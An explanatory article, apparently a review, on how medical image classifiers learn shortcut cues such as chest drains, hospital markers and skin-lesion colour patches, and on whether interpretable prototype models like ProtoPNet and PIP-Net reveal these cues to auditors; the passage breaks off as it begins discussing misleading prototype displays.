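# Do Inherently Interpretable Models Reliably Expose Shortcut Features Before Deployment?

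## Radiology shortcuts and why ordinary testing misses them

A medical image classifier takes a picture, such as an X-ray, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which adjust millions of parameters to fit a large archive of labelled images. Nobody chooses by hand which image features a network uses, and sometimes it fits the labels through something other than the disease. The standard example is pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on later X-rays. Many of the pneumothorax X-rays in a hospital archive therefore show a tube, and a classifier can do well on that archive by detecting the tube.

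Such a classifier fails the patients who need it. Patients with a chest tube have already been diagnosed and treated, but someone who arrives at an emergency department with an undiagnosed pneumothorax has no tube, and the only sign on the X-ray may be a faint line at the edge of the lung. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, note that an unrecognised pneumothorax can become life-threatening, and that the portable X-rays common in emergency and intensive care revealed between 9 and 75 per cent of cases in earlier studies. A model could help find the missed cases, but not by detecting tubes. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that a model of this kind might clear emergency patients because they had no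 chest tube.

One proposed safeguard is to build classifiers whose workings a person can read, so that somebody notices the tube before a hospital starts using the system. How often this would work depends on what shortcuts look like and how they get past the tests developers already run.

### Shortcuts, AUC and reliance

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the condition, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and lists other names for shortcuts, including spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the program's task. A chest drain is excellent evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed a pneumothorax, so a program that searches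 archives for treated cases could properly use it, but it is a shortcut for a program that has to find new cases. Another disease in the image can also be a shortcut. Experiments with *RoentMod*, a tool that edits synthetic disease into real chest X-rays, showed that models trained to recognise many conditions at once use one disease as a hint for another.

Developers usually report a classifier's performance as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier gives each image a score, and images that score above a chosen threshold count as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random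 scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

The AUC comes from a test set of images that the developers kept out of training, usually those of a fraction of the patients in the same archive. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on the drain, because drains accompany pneumothoraces about as often in the held-back patients as in the rest.

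The arithmetic makes matters worse. Suppose that a share w of the positive test images show a drain, and that the test compares all the positives with one pool of negatives. Then

AUC (all) = w × AUC (drain) + (1 − w) × AUC (no drain)

Suppose w, the share of patients with the disease who have a chest drain, is 0.8. A model that ranks every drained patient above every patient without the disease, and guesses at random about the others, has an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A developer who relies on overall AUC will choose it over a model that uses the appearance of the lung and reaches 0.85 with or without a drain.

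A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes. It can also represent a cue, meaning that the information is somewhere inside it, without relying on it. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Small add-on classifiers could predict the patient's sex from the models' internal features with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97. The team cautioned that this does not show that the models use sex when they predict disease.

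### Chest drains

The usually cited figures for the drain come from Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification is their term for what happens when one label covers unlabelled subsets that differ in appearance and danger. They tested a pretrained network that reproduced a well-known chest X-ray system, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed examples of the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team computed an AUC for each group.

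The network scored 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for the original system. It scored 0.94 on drained cases and 0.77 on undrained cases. Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 for the drained group and 0.60 for the undrained group. The team found that 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the undrained patients, who were the ones in real danger, had little effect on the overall score.

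The discovery depended on a person who knew what a drain was and saw a pattern in the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit may miss rare subsets and that an auditor may not recognise the pattern. They also tried a simple automatic aid, k-means clustering, which groups images by the similarity of the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84 per cent of the images in a cluster with few errors and in 17 per cent of those in a cluster with many. The same method produced no useful split on a collection of bone X-rays, so it can prompt a human review but cannot replace one.

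A performance gap between cases with and without chest drains also doesn't prove that a model relies on the drains. Drained cases might be easier to detect, for instance because doctors put drains into the larger pneumothoraces. Settling this requires comparing cases of similar size, which researchers did some years later.

### Hospital tokens, side markers and portable scanners

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier would work in a hospital outside its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A network trained on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

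Scored separately on the two home hospitals, the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both below the pooled figure. This can happen because most pairs in the pooled comparison consist of a film with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and one without it from the NIH, and a model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

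The team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that most affect a network's output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right. But the network did not need the token. It divided each picture into 49 squares, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 35.7 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. The cue lay across most of the image, perhaps in traces of the scanning protocol, the processing or the file compression.

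To test whether differences in disease rates drove the effect, the team built five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent but with the cases split differently between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients from Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut therefore raised the internal score, which is the one developers normally see, while lowering the score on outside patients. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins of error, but the direction of the change is clear. Müller and Berens also found, in a comparison of repair methods, that reliance on a shortcut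 depended on how strongly the training data tied it to the label.

Training and testing within one hospital does not eliminate shortcuts. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network could distinguish inpatient ward images from emergency department images without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 versus 32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different makers. The archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted greys, and those images had distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

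Early COVID-19 classifiers were especially prone to the same mechanism because many developers took their positives from one collection and their negatives from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a classifier of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), using 408 positive images from journal figures and assorted websites and negatives from the NIH collection. The classifier lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A second classifier, trained on positives and negatives that both came from the Valencia region, had a similar drop when tested on the first dataset.

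DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the cause. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the side markers, the image borders and the diaphragm. A generative network that redrew negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative, also kept adding and removing markers. This evidence was only suggestive, so they tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Its odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the p-values, none of these moved the positive image's score as far as the marker did, and only four did so for the negative image. The exact magnitudes apply only to this pair of images, but the swap is a strict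 test of reliance because it changes the cue and leaves the rest of the image alone.

Testing at an outside hospital would have caught the tokens and the markers. DeGrave and colleagues point out that it would not catch everything, since patient positioning, patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam leave traces that networks can detect in either collection. If one of those correlates with the disease in both places, a model that relies on it will also do well on the outside test. The clearest example is the chest drain, which is the usual treatment at other hospitals too, so a model that detects the tube could score well there and still be useless for diagnosis.

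### Hip fractures and matched patients

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system. They also had data on each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain, a recent fall) and on how each scan was handled (including the machine, the department, the technician, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority). Image features alone were enough to identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and to predict fracture with an AUC of 0.78.

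The team then rebuilt the test set by keeping its 207 fracture images and pairing each with a fracture-free image, chosen in four different ways. The AUC was 0.77 with random pairing and 0.76 with matching on age and sex. Also matching on body mass, pain and falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding the handling variables lowered it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than chance, so the model had relied on differences in the patients' circumstances. Matching on age and sex alone, as a few earlier studies had done, did not reveal this.

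This design removes the association between cue and label across a group of patients but leaves each image unchanged, so it cannot show which of the variables the model used for its prediction. It also requires good records, which the largest public X-ray collections lack. Unlike a list of suspicious features, though, it lets an auditor measure how much of the model's performance the suspected variables account for.

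The same procedure can also clear a model. Badgeley and colleagues applied it to a hip-fracture network built by Gale and colleagues, and the network's AUC stayed at 0.99 even with full matching. The test was less demanding because the data had fewer variables to match on, but there are reasons to believe the result. Gale's system first cropped the image to the hip joint and worked at much higher resolution than the Mount Sinai model. It also had about twice as many training images, 12 per cent of which showed fractures, against 3 per cent for Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model had 572 fracture images to learn from and used features from a network built for everyday photographs. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that the shortage of fractures pushed it towards the other variables. Shortcuts are therefore not inevitable, and a method for exposing them must be able to avoid flagging a sound model.

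### The same problem in newer models

These cases date from 2018 to 2020, and the models have changed considerably since. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to their task. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. The overall results were good, with AUCs up to 0.964. The team then took the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces and split them by whether a chest tube was present.

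With the network frozen and only a final layer trained, most models did well on images with a tube, and two of them detected 96.7 and 95.6 per cent of the pneumothoraces. Without a tube, no model beat random guessing. Retraining the whole network helped, and the better results were then 72.0 and 58.6 per cent. Every pneumothorax in this comparison was small, so the gap is unlikely to arise simply because drained cases are larger. In this collection tubes were, if anything, slightly more common among the smallest pneumothoraces (77 per cent) than among the largest (71 per cent). The models also outlined the air poorly, with or without a tube, as one would expect if they had been recognising the tube.

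Sourget and colleagues found the same pattern in five of their six models, which scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted precision-recall measure when the images contained drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose.

The newest result is less clear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of MedCLIP, one of those six models. They found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. That gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. An automatic detector produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images checked by eye contained a drain despite a "no drain" label. The paper's counts also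 divide the patients without pneumothorax by drain. If each AUC compares positives and negatives with the same drain status, a classifier that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

By the same counts, 63 per cent of the positive test images show drains, compared with the 80 per cent reported in 2019. The lower share fits the 2019 results better. Weighting the figures of 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without gives an average of 0.88 at 63 per cent and 0.91 at 80 per cent, and the overall figure in 2019 was 0.87. The two teams may have used different test images.

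### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Once someone has identified a shortcut, dealing with it can be simple. Wang and colleagues discarded every image that showed a drain and built their system on the rest. Identifying the shortcut is harder, and in the older cases it took a patient radiologist, a set of heatmaps or unusually complete records.

A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after a black-box model has been trained. An inherently interpretable model computes its prediction from parts that a person can inspect, so those parts are the explanation. For images, the two main families are prototype models, which compare an image with stored examples, and concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to make the final prediction.

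The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the black box could replace it, and that users cannot tell which inputs those are. She adds that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly alike on the same photograph of a dog. She also disputes the common assumption that interpretability reduces accuracy, since people who can see how a model works are better placed to find and fix its mistakes. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

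A heatmap that lights up the side of the chest might mean the model is using the drain or the rim of air next to it. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, observe that a model can stay biased even when its map looks reasonable. Still, heatmaps did lead researchers to the metal token and the COVID-19 side markers. They raised suspicions, which the marker swap then confirmed.

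Rudin's argument shows that the parts of an interpretable model produce its prediction, but not that a person who looks at those parts will understand them correctly. In image models, the parts usually come out of a deep network. The historical cases cannot settle whether people would understand the parts correctly, because the models in those cases were all black boxes.

### What it takes to expose a shortcut

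An auditor is anyone who inspects a model before deployment to decide whether it is fit for use. An interpretable model exposes a shortcut to an auditor only if four conditions hold.

1. The model represents the cue in a part that people can inspect. A drain is a compact object and could easily fill a stored example. The hospital signature that covered most of an NIH image has no such obvious home, and no radiologist drawing up a list of concepts would think to include file compression.

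2. The display shows the cue. The screen has to put the tube in front of the auditor. If it shows a patch of chest wall while the part responds to the tube that crosses it, the auditor sees anatomy.

3. The auditor judges the cue improper. A metal letter in the corner of the film is an easy call. A drain is harder, since every radiologist knows that drains and pneumothoraces go together, and a highlighted diaphragm or a second disease can pass for sound medicine.

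4. A test confirms reliance. A strange-looking part may carry almost no weight in the prediction, and an auditor who rejected every model with one would throw out good models. At Mount Sinai, the scanner model was perfectly legible in the hip X-rays. Until the researchers rebuilt their test set, that was compatible with a fracture model that ignored the scanner altogether.

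## How prototype models bring a shortcut into view

A prototype model can show its stored examples as crops from training images. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, at least one of the crops should contain a drain. The design therefore aims to meet the first two conditions for exposure, which are an inspectable part that holds the cue and a display that shows it. How well it meets them depends on how the model computes its scores and where its examples come from.

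### Scoring an image in ProtoPNet

Most of these models descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues built to identify birds and cars (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). An ordinary convolutional network first turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a patch feature, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes the corresponding region of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length.

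For each prototype, the model measures the squared distance d² to all 49 patch features, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. It then converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When patch and prototype are identical, d² is 0 and the similarity is log(1/ε), or 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. A d² of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a d² of 0.25 gives 1.6. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1, so the similarity approaches 0 but never becomes negative. A close match therefore scores much higher than a rough one.

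The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. This score measures how well the best-matching region fits, but not where the region lies or how many others match. The model multiplies each prototype's score by a weight, adds up the results for each class and converts the totals into probabilities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.392 for the wing. Both scores count toward the woodpecker total. On the bird images, adding the prototype layer lowered a network's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and some networks became more accurate.

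### Why a shortcut makes a good prototype

Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, with ten prototypes for each class. The loss adds two terms to the usual classification error. The cluster term falls when every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class, and the separation term falls when the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. The model then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch feature from a training image of the same class. After this step, called projection, each prototype is the feature of a real image crop, which justifies showing that crop to a person. The last stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that explanations rely mostly on an image's resemblance to the prototypes of the predicted class.

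A chest drain makes a good prototype at every stage of training. A single drain prototype lowers the cluster term for every image that shows a drain. It also lowers the separation term, because few images without a pneumothorax contain anything similar. The faint line that a pneumothorax produces at the edge of the lung does worse on both terms, and nothing in the objective favours the disease over the drain.

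ProtoPNet automatically prunes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because Chen and colleagues noticed that these usually show background. This step doesn't remove shortcuts, since their nearest patches come mostly from one class.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. But a chest drain is also a representative part of the data, so the last reason doesn't protect against shortcuts.

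### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has two classes, pneumothorax and no pneumothorax, and only three of its prototypes carry any weight. The numbers below are invented, with ε set at 0.0001. The patient has a drain, and the lung has partly re-expanded, so the line at its edge is faint.

| Training crop | Best match in the new X-ray | d² | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
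| Chest wall crossed by a drain | The patient's drain | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 5.5 for pneumothorax |
| Edge of a collapsed lung | Faint line near the top of the lung | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 for pneumothorax |
| Lung markings that reach the chest wall | The opposite lung | 0.10 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 for no pneumothorax |

Pneumothorax scores 6.8 points against 2.4, which converts to a probability of 99 per cent. About four fifths of the 6.8 points come from the drain.

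A patient from the emergency department might have the same faint line but no drain. The closest match to the drain prototype might then be the edge of a rib, with a d² of 1.5 and a similarity of 0.5, which adds 0.6 points. Pneumothorax gets 1.9 points against 2.4, the probability drops to 38 per cent, and the model misses the case.

An auditor can review the crops and their weights as soon as training ends, before the model scores any patient, and see that the crop with the largest weight contains a tube. The auditor can also remove the drain row from the first patient's score and redo the sum, which leaves 1.3 points against 2.4 and a probability of 25 per cent. A heatmap allows neither step, because it has no list of parts to review and no sum to redo.

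The table makes the method look easier to use than it is, because its first two columns are in words. A real display has only pictures, which the auditor has to put into words. ProtoPNet draws the smallest rectangle around the most active 5 per cent of pixels, which is at least 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-pixel image. On a chest X-ray, a box that size includes ribs, lung and soft tissue along with any tube, so an auditor can easily name the wrong thing.

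### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix a different weakness. Its toy example is a set of drawings in which two children are happy whenever the sun or a dog is present. Because the sun and the dog predict the same label, a model like ProtoPNet can learn a single prototype that responds to both. A prototype could combine a drain and a pleural line in the same way, and the auditor would see a confusing mixture of crops.

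PIP-Net avoids this by learning its prototypes before it uses any labels. Each output channel of the network serves as one prototype, so the model doesn't measure distances to stored vectors. The version used for medical images has 768 channels. At each location in the image, the channel values add up to one, which pushes each location towards a single prototype. A prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is the highest value of its channel anywhere in the image.

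This first stage makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to assign matching regions to the same prototype. Another loss term requires every prototype to appear in each batch, because assigning every region to one prototype would otherwise satisfy the first term. Only the second stage uses labels, to fine-tune the prototypes and learn the weights that connect them to the classes.

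Those weights cannot be negative, and training drives most of them to exactly zero. A class score is therefore a short sum of presence scores times weights, and each prototype can only add to it. PIP-Net uses these sums directly when it makes a prediction, whereas ProtoPNet always converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one. If no relevant prototype appears in an image, every class scores zero and PIP-Net abstains.

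After the first stage, the prototypes represent recurring patterns in the images, whether or not those patterns are useful. The weights after the second stage show which of them contribute to the prediction.

### Coloured patches on skin images

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on four two-class medical tasks. Two used public collections, ISIC for skin lesions and MURA for bone X-rays from the shoulder to the fingers, and two used hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. Accuracy was 94.1 per cent on the skin images, 82.1 on MURA, 94.0 on the hips and 77.3 on the ankles. Each trained model had between 29 (ankles) and 119 (skin) prototypes with nonzero weight, few enough for a person to look through.

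The skin images contain a well-known shortcut feature. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured oval patch beside them, apparently a colour calibration chart, and none of the malignant ones do. Using outlines of the patches from earlier research, the team counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20 per cent of the regions where it appeared overlapped a patch, and 43 prototypes met this test.

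To check whether the model relied on the patch, they tested it on malignant images into which researchers had pasted one. They then set the weights of the patch-related prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the tests.

| Test images | Correct before disabling (%) | Correct after disabling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0 | 69.3 |
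| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Of the 361 malignant images in the test set, PIP-Net detected about 242 without the pasted patch and about 33 with it. Disabling the prototypes brought the number back to about 237. Since PIP-Net's weights cannot be negative, the patch reduced detection by raising the benign score. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. Benign images make up 88 per cent of the test set, so a model that called everything benign would score 88 per cent, and the patches made half of the benign images trivially easy to classify.

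The repair also barely changed accuracy on the real benign images with patches. The average number of relevant prototypes found in them fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but the model still classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly. The patch may still have some influence, because accuracy on malignant images is 3.6 points lower with a pasted patch than without one, but this gap is small compared with the original 58-point drop.

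This is the clearest demonstration that a prototype model can carry a shortcut in parts that people can see and switch off, but it is much weaker evidence that an auditor would have discovered the patches. The team chose ISIC because it contained a known artefact, and they found the prototypes using outlines that already marked it. Nauta and colleagues argue that someone without outlines could have picked out the patch-related prototypes by hand, since there were only 119 to review. That is plausible because the patches are large and brightly coloured, but they did not try it. The pasting test would also have exposed the problem in a black-box model, if somebody had thought to test for the patch.

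### The hip view of patients who cannot move

While looking through the hip X-ray prototypes, the team unexpectedly found that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture responded only to one particular view of the hip. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move, and not in standard outpatient examinations. In some images the edge of the bed is visible. Patients with a broken hip usually cannot move, so the view itself predicts a fracture.

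The cue resembles the portable-scanner marker on chest X-rays, which also reflects how ill a patient was when the image was taken. The case is also similar to that of the Mount Sinai hip model, but Badgeley and colleagues needed detailed hospital records to find the problem there, whereas the Dutch team needed only the crops and someone who knew when the hospital uses the view.

They then disabled every prototype tied to the view. For roughly half of the images taken from that angle, the model gave a score of zero and so abstained, because the disabled prototypes had been its only evidence for a fracture. The skin model still had other prototypes to use after its repair, but the hip model had no evidence to use for exactly the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and fixing that takes retraining.

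Nauta and colleagues are probably right to conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, but their test does not rule out another explanation. A broken hip looks different from a different angle, so a sound model might also need fracture prototypes that respond in only one view. Disabling all of them would remove real evidence along with any shortcut, so the scores would fall to zero whether or not the model had learned one. A stricter test, which the paper does not report, would count how often the model predicted a fracture in immobile patients with intact hips who were imaged in the same view.

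The two fracture prototypes with the largest weights in the hip model are even harder to judge. One consistently marks the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the break often lies slightly below. The team suggests that the white lines there may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which come with age and make a fracture more likely. The other marks the lesser trochanter, a bony bump further down, which coincides with the break in some images but lies below it in others. The team left open whether these prototypes show evidence of a fracture or another shortcut. Both crops show ordinary hip anatomy, so an auditor would have little reason to object.

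### Casts, metal and rotated text

The ankle X-rays contained a shortcut similar to the chest drain. One prototype that counted towards a fracture responded to plaster casts and splints, which patients wear after a doctor has diagnosed the fracture. These images came from follow-up visits that the team had meant to exclude, so the prototype exposed an error in the data as well as a shortcut. The same prototype also responded to some images of plain soft tissue, which shows that one prototype can mix two features.

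In MURA, most of the prototypes for the abnormal class showed metal plates, screws and artificial shoulders. MURA's labels count such hardware as an abnormality, so the model was doing its assigned task even though the prototypes looked like a shortcut. The same prototypes would be a serious problem in a model for detecting new fractures. An auditor who sees only a crop of a metal plate cannot tell the two cases apart without knowing how the labels were defined.

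The team found a prototype for normal bones that responded to rotated text. They called it a spurious correlation but did not disable it or measure its effect, so how much the prediction depends on the text is unknown. In the hip images, the first training stage also produced a prototype for text in the upper right corner of a few images. That stage uses no labels, so the prototype shows only that the pattern exists in the data. Several other prototypes, for markers, tags and background, ended up with no weight, so they cannot affect the predictions.

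### Hospital text in a pneumonia model

A more controlled test used ProtoPNet and deliberately linked hospital to diagnosis. *Demonstrating the risk of imbalanced datasets in Chest x-ray image-based diagnostics* (2022) combined the NIH's ChestX-ray14 with Stanford's CheXpert, drawing 1,099 training images with pneumonia and 1,099 without from each source. It used these to build 11 training sets, each with equal numbers of images with and without pneumonia. Across the sets, the share of pneumonia images from the NIH rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, while the share of images without pneumonia from the NIH fell from 100 to 0 per cent.

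When the hospital perfectly predicted the label in the training data, the models scored close to 100 per cent on test images with the same arrangement and close to 0 with the arrangement reversed. On a balanced test set, where hospital and label were unrelated, they scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The model trained on balanced data scored highest on that test, at 63.89 per cent. Pneumonia is hard to see on an X-ray, so the team repeated the experiment with an easier task, separating images with any abnormality from those with none. The best balanced score rose to 73.01 per cent, and the models still picked up the hospital whenever the training data were unbalanced, though less severely.

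These scores alone show that the models detected the hospital, and the prototypes helped explain how. In the model with a 90:10 split, one prototype for the class without pneumonia responded to several kinds of text printed on the Stanford images. Text began to appear among the learned features at a split of 60:40, and with balanced data the highlighted areas moved to the centre of the image.

The team made those pictures with prototypical relevance propagation, not ProtoPNet's standard display. This added calculation traces a prototype's similarity score back through the network's layers to individual pixels. It works much like a post-hoc explanation of each prototype, although the paper presents it as part of a self-explaining model. When the team compared the two displays on other artefacts, they described ProtoPNet's own heatmaps as "inconclusive and coarse".

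The added maps had a smaller advantage in a masking test. The team replaced the least active half of each map's pixels with random values and measured how far the prototype's similarity score fell. The fall should be small if the map has marked the right pixels. In the balanced model, the score fell by an average of 48.4 per cent with the added maps and 52.6 per cent with ProtoPNet's own. The added maps also did better at one extreme of imbalance (9.7 against 13.1 per cent) but slightly worse at the other (12.9 against 12.5 per cent).

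The team did not erase the text and rerun the models, so it is unknown how much of the hospital signal comes from the text. Zech and colleagues had identified the hospital from most parts of an X-ray, including parts without text. The printed letters may be only the part of the signal that people can read, and an auditor who had them removed might wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

Balancing the hospitals also left other shortcuts in place. The learned prototypes included chest tubes, drips and glucose bottles, and in the balanced model a prototype for the class without pneumonia responded to a chest tube. This experiment counted pneumothorax as "not pneumonia", so a patient without a tube scores lower for that class, which moves the prediction closer to pneumonia.

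### When the model learns too little, or the heatmap is enough

All of these models had to choose between two classes. A general chest X-ray system has to handle many findings at once, and standard prototype models can fail at that task before anyone inspects them. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on CheXpert's 14 labels with the public code and default settings. ProtoPNet reached an average AUC of 0.502, no better than chance. PIP-Net produced usable predictions for only two labels, "no finding" (0.84) and "support devices" (0.61).

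They suspect that both training methods assume one label per image. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together, and ProtoPNet's separation term then penalises a region that properly supports both. They did not test this explanation, and better settings might help. Training a separate model for each disease can also help. Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, using decision trees that check for one prototype after another. With 31 checks, the trees averaged an AUC of 0.853 on ChestX-ray14, against 0.847 for a conventional network. With a single check, they averaged 0.779, so the more accurate trees also gave an auditor more crops to review.

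Wienholt and colleagues used a model without prototypes. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so a map of the squares shows exactly where the evidence came from. It matched a conventional network on ten findings (AUC 0.907 against 0.908). In one patient whom it wrongly diagnosed with pneumothorax, the map followed the course of a chest tube. Three kinds of heatmap applied to the conventional network also highlighted the tube, but less clearly. A transparent model may therefore show a compact, high-contrast cue like a drain more clearly, but heatmaps can reveal it too.

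This design has more difficulty exposing image characteristics that identify a hospital. The team notes that a manufacturer's image processing affects all the squares alike, so the map looks uniform and cannot isolate the source. Prototype models face a similar difficulty. When a cue is present throughout the image, the best match can fall anywhere, and the crop will show whatever anatomy is there.

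### What the researchers already knew

The skin, hip and pneumonia studies show that prototype models can expose a real shortcut, and the skin study also tests convincingly whether the model relied on it. None of them measures how often prototype models expose shortcuts. Researchers already knew about the coloured patches, and the pneumonia team had built the link between hospital and label themselves. The hip view is the best example of an unplanned discovery, but the people who found it had developed the model, were looking for shortcuts and had access to local knowledge about emergency X-rays. Nobody gave the crops to an outside auditor who did not know whether there was a shortcut to find.

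It is also unknown how many shortcuts the inspections missed. A few ankle prototypes with low but non-zero weights are candidates, because they marked places with no apparent medical relevance, such as the soft tissue on top of the foot. Nauta and colleagues left them for future work. Estimating a miss rate would require a complete list of the cues a model uses, which nobody has for an ordinary hospital archive.

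In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging, many of which use prototypes for purposes other than explanation. Only 26 gave explanations based on image parts or whole cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The reviewers chose the core papers largely for new methods, so these figures do not describe everyday practice. The chest X-ray team suggests that radiologists could use its trees to check a model before deployment, but no radiologist has formally evaluated the displays.

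## When a displayed prototype misstates what the model uses

An auditor who reviews prototypes has to assume that each one responds to what its crop shows. That was true in the invented chest drain example, where the crop with the largest weight contained a tube and the tube supplied most of the score. ProtoPNet's design does not guarantee it. The model compares feature vectors from deep inside a network, and a separate step then draws a box on an image to show the best match. The box can lie on healthy lung while the score depends on a drain elsewhere in the image or on an invisible property of the file.

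### Matches that look right for the wrong reason

For the display to work, the model must rate two patches as similar exactly when a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of this requirement in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets that recognise 200 bird species.

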